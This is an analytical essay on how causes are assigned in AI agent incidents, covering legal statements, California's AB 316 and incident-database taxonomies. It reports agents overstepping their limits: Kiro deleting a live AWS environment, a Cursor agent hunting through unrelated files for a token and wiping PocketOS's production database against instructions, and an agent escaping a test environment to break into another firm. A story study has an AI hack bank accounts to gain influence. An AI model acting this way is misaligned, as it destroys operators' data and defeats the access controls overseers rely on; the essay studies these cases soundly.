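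A manager can choose a repair without knowing each cause's share of the outages. The manager can see from the rates, but not from a share of 54 percent, that replacing the AI prevents no further outages once access is narrow and prevents 45 outages if the work requires broad access.

### How people pick one cause

Headlines and database fields still tend to name a single cause. Much philosophical work on causation doesn't help choose one, because it takes what Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call an egalitarian view. On this view, if an email needed both the author's click and electricity reaching the laptop to go out, both are equally causes. Outside philosophy, almost everyone would mention the click and take the electricity for granted.

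Hart and Honoré, whose idea of a necessary member of a sufficient set became the NESS test, offered two principles to explain such selections. One is abnormality. What counts as normal affects which cause people name, even when the physical process is the same. If a hurricane flattens a town that has never had one, people name the hurricane as the cause, but if the town has one every year, they are more likely to name the failure to build stronger houses.

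*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) develops a related account, in which norms include both what usually happens and what ought to happen. On this account, norms influence which counterfactuals people consider relevant, and so which causes they pick. Someone who thinks the engineer should have had narrower access will readily imagine what would have happened without the broad access, and so will tend to name that access as the cause of the outage.

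On this account, it is understandable that Amazon selected the broader-than-expected access as the cause, because such access is abnormal. But according to the Financial Times, the missing review was abnormal too. The agent's choice is harder to judge because it isn't clear which norm applies. Deleting a live environment is strange for an experienced engineer but may be ordinary for a coding agent.

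Under this principle, an AI that fails more often could be named as the cause less often. As people learn to expect a certain mistake from agents, the mistake becomes less abnormal, and the failure to guard against it stands out more, as in the town with yearly hurricanes. The senior AWS employee who called the outages "entirely foreseeable" may already have been thinking this way. This may not matter much for a newspaper headline, but it would distort a database that researchers use to measure how often agents fail.

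Another theory is that people name the factor that would be most useful to change. With the invented rates, that would be the access setting, since narrowing it prevents 49 outages and replacing the AI prevents 45. The difference is small, and if one change costs more than the other, the ranking could easily reverse. If the company can't narrow the access without stopping the work, the theory predicts that people will name the AI.

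### Can an agent's choice displace the permission?

Hart and Honoré's other principle is that a free, deliberate and informed act can displace the conditions around it as the cause of an outcome. If someone knows that a hurricane is coming and secretly loosens the supports of a neighbour's roof, people name the sabotage, rather than the wind, as the cause of the collapse. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers argues that work in experimental psychology supports both principles.

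If an agent's choice had this effect, the permission would drop out of the explanation. Critics could simply say that the AI did it, and so could an operator who wanted to divert attention from its own settings. But the permission would still be a factual cause. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that Hart and Honoré wanted to divide the factors necessary for an effect into those that count as causes for legal responsibility and those that don't. A displaced condition is a necessary factor that doesn't count as a cause in this sense, like the wind without which the roof would presumably have survived.

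Whether or not software can act freely, most agent accidents would fail Hart and Honoré's requirements anyway, because the agent's choice was not informed. An engineer who deletes a live database while believing it to be a test copy has not made an informed choice, so the access setting that allowed the mistake remains a cause. The same is true when an agent confuses the two databases.

The strongest case for displacement would be an agent whose logs showed that it had correctly identified a live system, recorded that nobody wanted the system removed, and deleted it anyway, because this would resemble a deliberate human act. Investigators would still have good reasons to look beyond the agent. Its developers shaped how it selects actions, and its operator gave it a goal and the means to pursue it. An inquiry that stopped at the agent would also fail to identify a person who can answer for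 the act, as an inquiry that stops at a human saboteur does.

English law appears to be heading the same way. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce says that a criminal's independent decision to misuse a knife will probably break the chain of causation between the knife's manufacturer and the injury. It treats an AI's autonomous acts differently, and thinks a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for them "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that much will also depend on how closely someone supervised the system or should have.

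According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce sees no particular difficulty in applying the but-for test of factual causation to AI, but notes that courts sometimes ask instead whether someone "materially contributed" to the damage. The Law Gazette quotes the view of Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, that in most real examples the cause of harm is the use of AI, or sometimes the decision not to use it. Lavy comes closer to naming a single cause, a human decision, and leaves out both the agent's choice and the access setting.

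### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

Lawmakers acted before any defendant was known to have used such a defence successfully, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). It cites an attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

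The business group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about causation. The Senate amended it on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The final text still lets a defendant present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

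AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not supply a test of causation. Plaintiffs still have to prove that the defendant's conduct caused their harm, and a defendant can still reply that the harm would have happened anyway. Amazon's public explanation of the December outage would also be allowed, because Amazon blames the access setting and denies that the AI was the cause.

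The text doesn't define "autonomously caused". The Senate committee took the ban to cover the claim that an AI caused the harm on its own. On the joint-causation view, that claim is nearly always false, because somebody gave the agent its task and its access. An analysis for the Assembly, the California Legislature's lower house, described the ban more broadly, as covering the argument that a system's independence absolves the defendant. On that reading, a company could not claim that the agent's choice displaced the company's own conduct as the cause of the harm.

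But the same company may present evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That evidence can serve much the same purpose as the banned argument without mentioning autonomy, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

### How the agent got its access

In some incidents, the agent's own actions help determine what it can access, so its permissions are not all fixed before it makes any choices. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers record how an agent gained access to each tool, for instance by using a user's credentials or creating its own account. Sorting incidents by how the agent gained access shows how the permission and the agent's choice combined in each.

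#### Granted for the task

Sometimes an agent does damage with access that it needed for its task. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to log in to a desktop computer over the network, then walked away and forgot about it. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the agent then made changes that left the computer unusable. Denying it the login would have prevented the damage, but would also have made the task impossible. It would be more useful to limit which commands the agent can run after logging in, have it stop once it has connected, or monitor it.

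#### Inherited from the user

At AWS, according to the Financial Times's sources, Kiro had the same permissions as its engineer. Perhaps nobody ever decided that it needed permission to delete this environment. When an agent inherits an engineer's permissions, the company can often narrow the agent's access without affecting the work, so "misconfigured access" is a natural description. The agent's choice is also easiest to overlook in these cases, because every action appears under the engineer's authority.

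#### Found by the agent

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the PocketOS production database. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane, the company's founder, described the event the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to the post, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for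 adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for any operation, including deletion. A single command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

Railway's account agrees on the main events. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's system responded as it would have to an automated deployment job. This is close to Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused its outage, and it is true of how Railway's system handled the command. But a deployment job runs the steps that someone wrote for it, so it wouldn't respond to an obstacle by searching unrelated files for a token. Unlike Amazon, Railway also acknowledged the agent's choice. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something unrelated.

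The two accounts differ on the configuration. Crane says Railway's tokens had no limits on what they could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane has confirmed the recovery, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

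After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the command would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked, and that it had broken its instructions against destructive actions. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes before acting doesn't always match the process behind its action. The delete command, which both accounts reproduce, is much better evidence. If the agent did guess, though, its choice was uninformed, so under Hart and Honoré's principle it could not have displaced the earlier conditions as causes.

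On these accounts the deletion had at least five but-for causes: the token in the file, the token's excessive power, the agent's search, its choice to delete, and a system that carried out deletions at once. Railway already gave people who deleted something through its website 48 hours to undo it, and has since extended this to deletions requested by programs. The change protects against deletions by any actor, including an agent that finds another token.

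Accounts of the incident still differed on the cause. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

In the three-condition model, the access either permits deletion or it doesn't, and the agent then chooses whether to delete. At PocketOS, however, the agent could delete the database only because it had first looked for a token and used it. An investigator who asks what would have happened under "the same access" must therefore decide whether that means a token stored somewhere on the machine or a token already in use. In the first case, a person in the agent's place might never have opened the file containing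 the token.

#### Gained against a restriction

An agent may also get past a barrier meant to keep it out. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* mentions a reported 2026 case in which an agent left a controlled test environment and broke into another company's systems. "Misconfigured access" describes such an event poorly, since the operator had tried to prevent the access. The weakness in the barrier is still a factual cause, because a stronger barrier would have stopped the agent. But the agent's choices helped cause both the access and what followed from it.

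This affects the earlier calculation, which assumed that narrow access stays narrow. Suppose an AI with narrow access causes 10 outages per 10,000 tasks rather than 1, because it sometimes finds a forgotten token or bypasses a block. Narrowing the access then prevents 40 of the AI's 50 outages, or 80 percent, while replacing the AI with a person still prevents 90 percent. Replacing the AI is now the more effective repair, even though the rates under broad access have not changed.

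## How incident taxonomies code causes

The PocketOS deletion had at least five but-for causes, but a database field may have room for only one. On the substitution view, a record can reasonably list either the AI or the configuration, while on the joint-causation view it is incomplete unless it lists both. The difference matters because most people who use an incident database look only at the codes, or at totals of those codes, and don't read the reports behind each entry.

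A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for using them, and coding an incident means assigning it to those categories. The public AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm from AI, displays codes from three taxonomies, each created by a different group. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, each taxonomy must meet a standard of quality and completeness, but the group that contributed it remains responsible for it. The groups don't have to reconcile their codes, so one incident can have several codes that seem to conflict.

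### MIT's single main cause

The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts AI risks into categories and applies the same categories to real incidents. Its causal taxonomy has fields for timing (before or after the system went into use), intent, and the main cause (the Entity field).

The choices for Entity are AI, Human and Other. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, AI means the risk comes from the AI system's own decisions or actions. Human covers actions such as choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously or using one improperly. Other is for cases where the main cause is something else or ambiguous.

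The Cost Explorer outage could be coded as either AI or Human. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro decided to delete the environment, which was an action of the AI system. If Amazon is right, somebody gave a role too much access, which was a human action, and letting an agent work with that access was arguably improper use. Both accounts can be true, so someone who had read Amazon's entire internal review could still defend either code. Other also fits, because the choice between AI and Human is ambiguous.

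The AI Incident Database codes the Entity in its Cost Explorer entry as AI and the intent as "unintentional". It marks the entry as machine-classified, meaning that a language model read the reports and picked the categories. The definition of Entity helps explain the result, because the field records which entity "is presented as the main cause". That wording suits a taxonomy of risks described in documents, since a single document usually presents one main cause, but an incident may have many documents that disagree. Of the five reports in the Cost Explorer entry, four have headlines that attribute the outage to an AI tool, and the fifth is Amazon's denial. AI is a fair summary of those reports, but it doesn't establish what happened inside AWS.

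#### The counts

The AI Incident Database shows these totals for the Entity field:

| Entity | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 699 | 71% |
| Human | 281 | 28% |
| Other | 8 | 1% |

The only date given for these figures is the year 2026 at the foot of the page. They cover 988 incidents, well short of the database's whole collection. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET study from October 2025, reported that the database already had more than 1,200.

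MIT's pages report trends but no newer totals. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share of incidents attributed to humans rather than AI has risen every year since 2021. The totals may change even without new incidents, because the team announced in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) that it would reclassify the full set of reports with a different model and revised instructions.

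The intent field gives a clue to what the 699 contains. The classifier marked 416 of the 988 incidents as intentional. Even if all 281 Human incidents and all 8 Other incidents were intentional, that would leave

416 − 281 − 8 = 127

intentional incidents, and every one of them must have AI as its main cause. It is unlikely that 127 AI systems set out to do harm. The largest risk category in the database is misuse by malicious actors, with 283 incidents, so many of the 127 are probably scams and fakes in which a person had the intention and software produced the content. The definition of AI as a cause allows this, since one of its examples is "generating harmful content". But a reader who takes 699 as the number of times an AI system went wrong will be badly misled.

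### CSET's threshold and autonomy level

CSET's harm taxonomy requires a direct link between the AI system and the harm, which Hoffmann and Frase define with a but-for test. A system can meet this requirement without being the main cause, however many human errors also contributed.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page sets out the form that annotators use to code incidents. Two annotators code each incident independently, and colleagues then review their work. One field records whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome, with the options yes, no and maybe. Annotators can choose yes only if the harm "may not have occurred if the technology acted differently".

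Hoffmann and Frase wrote that the harm *would* not have occurred, but the form says "may", which lowers the threshold. Suppose hospital software misses a tumour and the patient dies, and treatment would have saved three in ten patients with a similar tumour. The patient may have lived if the software had flagged the tumour, but probably would not have. An annotator who follows the form can answer yes, while one who follows the paper should probably answer no.

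The form has a separate field for autonomy, with three levels:

- **Level 1:** the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight.
- **Level 2:** the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can override it in real time.
- **Level 3:** the system provides information or suggestions, and a person actively chooses to proceed.

CSET's form records the causal link separately from the level of autonomy, which would have helped in the argument over whether the Cost Explorer outage was an access issue or an autonomy issue. An annotator could record that Kiro's behaviour was linked to the outage whether or not a person was overseeing it. The autonomy level would probably be 3 if an engineer approved the deletion, and would be 1 if nobody was watching.

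CSET's form has no field for the system's permissions. An annotator could mention the misconfigured role in the notes, but a researcher couldn't then search for all the incidents in which an AI system had too much access.

### Known and potential technical failures

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers what went wrong technically. Outsiders seldom know this for certain, so Pittaras and McGregor designed the taxonomy to record informed guesses as well as facts (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). Annotators mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they have above-average confidence.

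Annotators work from what is easiest to know towards what is hardest. News reports nearly always reveal the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition. Annotators then look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and use them, along with expert knowledge, to infer how the system probably worked. They use the goal and the methods to infer which technical failures were likely. They link each label to a passage in the reports and explain why they chose it.

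Pittaras and McGregor labeled 41 incidents this way. About 49 percent of the labels were known and 51 percent potential, and the average incident had 3.78 technical failure causes. Even a record that leaves out human causes may therefore need to list several causes.

For the Cost Explorer outage, an annotator could label the goal as known but any technical failure only as potential. One possible failure is that Kiro mistook a live environment for one it could safely rebuild. The "potential" label lets the annotator record this possibility without treating anonymous sources as proof.

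If annotators guess wrongly about early incidents, though, later annotators who consult those entries may repeat the guess, making a failure look more common than it is. GMF also has no natural place for the misconfigured role, which was not a technical fault in the AI. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that safe design also depends on organisational processes, and planned to add other perspectives. Until someone adds them, a count of GMF causes will be skewed towards the AI, because most other causes are outside GMF's scope.

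### The OECD's "directly or indirectly"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a much broader causal rule. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including injury, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure.

The outage could still meet this definition if Amazon's explanation is correct. If Kiro deleted the environment, the use of an AI system led to the disruption, no matter who set up the role. Kiro need not have malfunctioned, because use is enough. The remaining doubt is whether a tool for viewing cloud bills counts as critical infrastructure. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to write its explanations, treated the tool as critical infrastructure because many businesses depend on cloud computing.

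These explanations can treat similar events differently. For Cost Explorer, the OECD entry refers to a malfunction "directly causing operational harm". A few weeks later, the monitor covered an accident in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran destructive commands while moving a server and wiped 2.5 years of data belonging to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site DataTalks.Club. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) links that harm to the use of the AI and to the lack of safeguards such as manual review.

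According to public accounts, both cases involved a coding agent, a live system and no effective review. The explanation for Grigorev's loss is close to the joint-causation view, while in the one for Cost Explorer the AI is the only cause given. This difference doesn't affect the OECD's total, because both count as AI incidents, but it would make a count of malfunctions based on the explanations unreliable.

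### Several mechanisms for one incident

CSET later turned from whether an AI system was linked to a harm to how the harm came about. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from a study of more than 200 incidents, then checked them on a random sample of 200. Three are intentional:

- **Harm by design:** the developer built the system to do harm.
- **Misuse:** a user turned the system to a harmful purpose that its developer did not intend.
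- **Attacks:** someone interfered with the system.

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failures:** the system made an error, malfunctioned or produced biased output.
- **Failures of human oversight:** people working with the system did not catch or correct a problem.
- **Integration harm:** the system worked properly but did damage because of where or how an organisation used it.

More than one mechanism can apply to the same incident. Hoffmann found AI failures in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism.

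The Cost Explorer outage seems to fit both AI failure and failure of human oversight. Integration harm is closest to Amazon's account, in which a working tool had unsuitable access, but whether it applies depends on whether the deletion was an error. If Kiro's developers would have wanted it to delete a faulty environment, and AWS had simply given it access to the wrong one, the deletion was integration harm rather than an AI failure.

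*Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, categorises causes and responsible entities separately. It criticises MIT's categories as too broad to distinguish algorithms from developers and the organisations that adopt them. The criticism applies to the AWS case, where "Human" could mean the engineer, whoever set up the role, the managers who hadn't enforced review, or Kiro's developers. Each would need to do something different to prevent another outage.

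### Five incidents compared

The table below applies the schemes and causal tests to five incidents. P marks a published code and D marks one derived from the rules. The deepfake fraud, which Hoffmann and Frase mention, is a 2019 scam that cost a British firm several hundred thousand dollars. The fraudsters reportedly used software to imitate an executive's voice and persuaded an employee to transfer the money.

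| Scheme or test | Cost Explorer outage | PocketOS deletion | Delhi metro crash | Uber crash | Deepfake fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT: main cause | AI (P) | AI (P) | Human (D) | AI (P) | Human, though AI also fits (D) |
| CSET: direct link to the AI? | Yes or maybe (D) | Yes (D) | No (P) | Yes (P) | Yes (D) |
| CSET: autonomy level | 1, 2 or 3 (D) | 1 or 2 (D) | Unclear (D) | 2 (D) | 3 (D) |
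| GMF: technical failure in the AI | Potential (D) | Potential (D) | None (D) | Known (D) | None (D) |
| OECD: AI incident? | Yes (P) | Yes (P) | Unclear (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) |
| CSET: mechanisms | AI failure, oversight failure (D) | AI failure (D) | None (D) | AI failure, oversight failure (D) | Misuse or harm by design (D) |
| Substitution: would another actor have caused it? | Unknown (D) | Probably not (D) | Yes (D) | Not an attentive driver (D) | Possibly (D) |
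| But-for: was the AI's behaviour a cause? | Yes, if Kiro chose deletion (D) | Yes (D) | No (D) | Yes (D) | Probably (D) |
| NESS: was the AI's behaviour a cause? | Yes, if Kiro chose deletion (D) | Yes (D) | No (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) |
| Joint causation: what combined? | Access, choice, missing review (D) | Token, choice, instant deletion (D) | No AI factor (D) | Late recognition, inattentive operator (D) | Imitated voice, fraudsters' plan, employee's payment (D) |

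There is the least disagreement about PocketOS. The published MIT classification codes the cause as AI, although the description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also mentions the "broadly scoped" token. The agent searched for that token, so it is hard to argue that any other tool would have done the same.

The Delhi metro crash shows that an event can be in the AI Incident Database without being an AI harm. CSET's researchers ruled the AI out as a cause because staff had not applied the brakes. The database's GMF codes for the crash still include "autonomous driving" as a known goal. The supporting passage for that code is a news report about the metro company sacking four officials after the brakes failed.

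It is harder to say whether the OECD's monitor would classify the Delhi crash as an AI incident. On a strict reading, it is not one, because the AI did not contribute to it. But OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) attributes a passenger's death to "a malfunction or operational error" in the safety mechanisms and still calls the train's operation a direct cause. The monitor might well apply the same broad reading to Delhi.

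The but-for and NESS tests give different results only for the deepfake fraud. If the fraudsters would have succeeded with an ordinary forged email, the imitated voice was not a but-for cause. But they sent no such email, so the voice was still a cause under the NESS test. The result of the substitution test is less certain, because a skilled human mimic might also have fooled the employee. Someone coding the incident with GMF would have no technical failure to record, because the software did exactly what its users wanted.

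### The Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. CSET classed the death as an AI harm because the car's software recognised Herzberg late. In the AI Incident Database, where the crash is *Incident 4*, the cause is also coded as the AI under the MIT scheme.

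The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. In November 2019 it named the probable cause as the failure of the operator, who had been looking at a phone, to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Investigators had not overlooked the software. Earlier that month, the NTSB had released more than 400 pages of documents showing that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019).

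A small model shows how both conclusions can be right. Let *L* stand for "the software does not brake in time" and *I* for "the operator does not brake in time". If the road, the car and the pedestrian are as they were, the crash *C* happens when both are true:

*C* = *L* ∧ *I*

Better software would have prevented the crash despite the operator's inattention, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented it despite the software, since police called the crash "entirely avoidable". Both failures were therefore but-for causes. CSET determined that the software failure was a cause, while the NTSB identified the operator's inattention as the most important one.

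The NTSB's choice fits Hart and Honoré's principle that people select abnormal conditions as causes. A test car is on the road partly because its software still makes mistakes, and Uber employed an operator to catch them. The operator's inattention departed from that plan, whereas the software's error was expected.

However, Hoffmann points out that people are bad at passively watching a machine for long periods. The US road safety regulator calls this problem "automation complacency" and blames it partly on how manufacturers design their systems. If inattention is predictable too, it is no more abnormal than the software's mistake, and Uber's decision to rely on a lone observer begins to seem more abnormal than either.

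Amazon's "user error", like the NTSB's probable cause, is a human failure in an accident where software also played a part. But the NTSB published its evidence about the software and listed contributing factors, whereas Amazon published a single cause and denied that AI was a cause.

### Why the codes disagree

The disagreements in the table have four sources, and each affects counts of "AI-caused" incidents differently.

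#### Different questions

CSET and the NTSB gave different answers about the Uber crash because they were answering different questions. One record can include both answers without contradiction, but comparing totals based on these different questions is misleading.

MIT's classifier coded AI as the main cause in 71 percent of incidents. Hoffmann found AI failures in only 44.5 percent of the sample, despite allowing several mechanisms per incident, which might be expected to raise the figure. Differences between the two sets of incidents may explain some of the gap. Misuse probably explains more of it, because an AI that produces a convincing fake voice hasn't failed, but a coder can still name it as the main cause of the fraud. Neither percentage should be cited as the share of incidents that AI caused.

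#### Different thresholds

Coders may ask the same question but require different amounts of causal involvement, and they count more incidents when they require less. Under the OECD's wording, "directly or indirectly", a distant contribution can be enough, whereas CSET requires a direct link.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* list coded incidents by sector, before and after applying CSET's definition of AI harm. The difference shows how many incidents a stricter definition can exclude.

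| Sector | All coded incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |

Applying the definition removes a quarter of transport incidents and more than half of education incidents, so it changes which sectors look most dangerous as well as the total. Besides the causal link, the definition requires an AI system, a harm or risk of harm, and somebody or something that experienced it. The charts don't show how many incidents were excluded only because they lacked the causal link.

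#### Missing facts

Some codes are uncertain because nobody outside the company knows what happened. We can't choose an autonomy level for Kiro without knowing whether the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon could settle this by publishing its review, but better coding rules would not help.

Taxonomies differ in how well they let coders record doubt. CSET's annotators can answer "maybe", and GMF's can choose "potential". Hoffmann left 48 of the 200 sampled incidents undecided between misuse and harm by design because the reports didn't contain enough information about the AI system. MIT's scheme allows "Other" for ambiguous cases, but the classifier used it for only 8 of 988 incidents. Most companies disclose little about their failures, so the main cause is unlikely to have been clear in all of the other 980.

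When coders can't or don't record doubt, they assign a definite cause even if the evidence is incomplete, and which way they err depends on who spoke to the press. Anonymous employees told the Financial Times about Kiro, so coders recorded the outage as an AI incident. If Amazon's statement had been the only account, they would probably have coded the same event as Human or left it out of the database. Companies can therefore lower the recorded number of AI-caused incidents by keeping their internal reviews private.

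#### A forced single choice

MIT's Entity field would be a problem even with perfect information, because a coder who knows that both the AI and a person caused an incident still has to leave one out. Suppose that in 20 of 100 hypothetical incidents the only cause worth recording is something the AI did, in 20 it is something a person did, and in 60 it is both.

| Coding rule | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
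| One cause, and the AI wins when both contributed | 80 | 20 |
| One cause, and the person wins when both contributed | 20 | 80 |
| Every cause | 80 | 80 |

The AI's total can be 20 or 80 on the same facts. A change in how the classifier codes causes, for example after a switch to a new model, could therefore be mistaken for a change in the incidents themselves.

When each incident is assigned a single cause, a cause's share can also fall while its incidents increase. Suppose 70 incidents are attributed to AI and 30 to humans in one year, then 105 and 95 the next. AI incidents have risen by half, but their share has dropped from 70 percent to 52.5 percent. The rising human share in MIT AI Risk Repository data is therefore poor evidence that AI systems have become more reliable. The same data show a sharp increase in incidents involving systems that generate images, video or voices, which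 now make up around half of all reports. More scams would raise the human share even if AI failures were also increasing.

Coding a single cause for each incident has advantages. The shares for each cause add up to 100 percent, readers can sort incidents quickly, and coders have to choose a cause instead of ticking every box. An entry with nine equally weighted causes would be accurate but nearly useless to a busy regulator. The NTSB names a probable cause and lists the contributing factors beside it, so readers get a main cause without losing the others.

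The MIT AI Risk Repository, whose classifier had to pick one category in each taxonomy, proposes scoring the relevance of every category instead. An incident could then score highly for both AI and Human. This would be an improvement as long as nobody reads the scores as shares of the causation, because joint causation can't be divided into shares. It would also help to define relevance by a counterfactual, since otherwise a high score might mean only that press reports mention AI a lot.

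I think a better record would list each factor that passes a but-for or NESS test, state the comparison used in the test, and use GMF's labels to show how well the evidence supports that factor. If the database also requires a main cause, the coder can name one and state its purpose, such as choosing a repair. For Cost Explorer, the broad access would be a known cause, while Kiro's choice to delete and the lack of review would be potential causes because Amazon has confirmed neither.

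Totals built from such records would be ranges. For incidents where an AI's choice was a cause, the outage would add one to the maximum count but not to the minimum. If Amazon confirmed what Kiro did, the outage would count toward the minimum too.

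## How consistently people name the cause

A field for the main cause records somebody's judgement, so any total built from it depends on how people judge the cause. They might work out what would have happened without each factor, as the but-for test requires, or they might look for whoever had control or whoever broke a rule. Two careful coders who read the same reports may still pick different causes.

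### The bank-hacking stories

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how ordinary people judge the cause of an AI incident. Participants in the UK and the US read a short story about an invented crime. In the story, Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to break into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

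Participants rated the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100. They rated how far each had caused the outcome, how much blame each deserved, how well each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely it would have been without each one's contribution. On this last question, a low score means the contribution was needed, so a clear but-for cause would score close to 0. A participant could give both the AI and the user the maximum rating.

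In the first study, 50 people gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. They also thought the loss less likely without the AI (16.1) than without the user (38.3), so the causal and counterfactual ratings were consistent with each other.

They diverged in the second study. About 160 people each read one of three versions of a story. The versions differed in who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the means. In the version where the AI chooses both, it learns that Brown wants to fund a political campaign and decides to gather money to increase its own influence.

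| Version | AI as cause | User as cause | Likelihood of loss without the AI | Likelihood of loss without the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack | 62.2 | 82.0 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| The user asks for money, the AI chooses hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| The AI chooses both goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 29.1 | 48.3 |

When the user ordered the hack, participants thought the loss would have been unlikely if either the user's or the AI's contribution had been missing, and the two counterfactual scores did not differ significantly. Yet they rated the user about 20 points more causal than the AI. The AI's causal rating also rose from 62 to 80 when it chose the means, while its counterfactual score stayed near 20.

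People gave counterfactuals some weight. Between the first two versions, the user's causal rating fell from 82 to 51, and participants also judged the loss more likely to have happened without him. But counterfactual scores can't explain a gap in causal ratings where those scores barely differ.

Participants could have given these answers while understanding the facts correctly. In the first version, the user's order and the AI's hacking were both but-for causes, and the low counterfactual scores are consistent with that. Participants then rated one cause above the other, which is cause selection. This result is compatible with Hitchcock and Knobe's account, in which norms affect which counterfactuals people find relevant.

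Individual ratings also varied widely around the averages. In the first version, ratings of the AI as a cause had a standard deviation of 30 points, so neither a 35 nor a 90 was unusual.

### Control or rule-breaking?

Rule-breaking can't be the whole explanation. In the version with the order, the user broke the law by giving it, the AI broke the law by carrying it out, and the AI was closer to the loss. In an earlier experiment by Lagnado and other colleagues, both actors were people, and participants generally picked the one who carried out the act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as less free to refuse than a person, and so attribute control to whoever gave the order.

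Participants' written explanations in the first study give this some support. About 26 percent mentioned intent or foresight, 20 percent autonomy and 18 percent a broken norm. But the paper doesn't report checking whether two people would sort the explanations the same way, and the studies didn't measure perceived control directly.

An AI that chose its own goal did not score higher than one that chose only the means, so autonomy alone doesn't explain the ratings. They seem to depend on who selected the harmful act, which is close to what "choice" means in the dispute over Kiro. If people reason the same way about the Cost Explorer outage, those who believe Kiro chose deletion will name the AI, and those who believe the engineer requested it will name the engineer.

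Some participants may also have responded to the stories' wording rather than to the events. The version with the order calls Brown "a malicious user", while the version without a specified means adds that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". Incident coders face the same problem because they depend on descriptions written by journalists or companies.

#### Swapping the person and the AI

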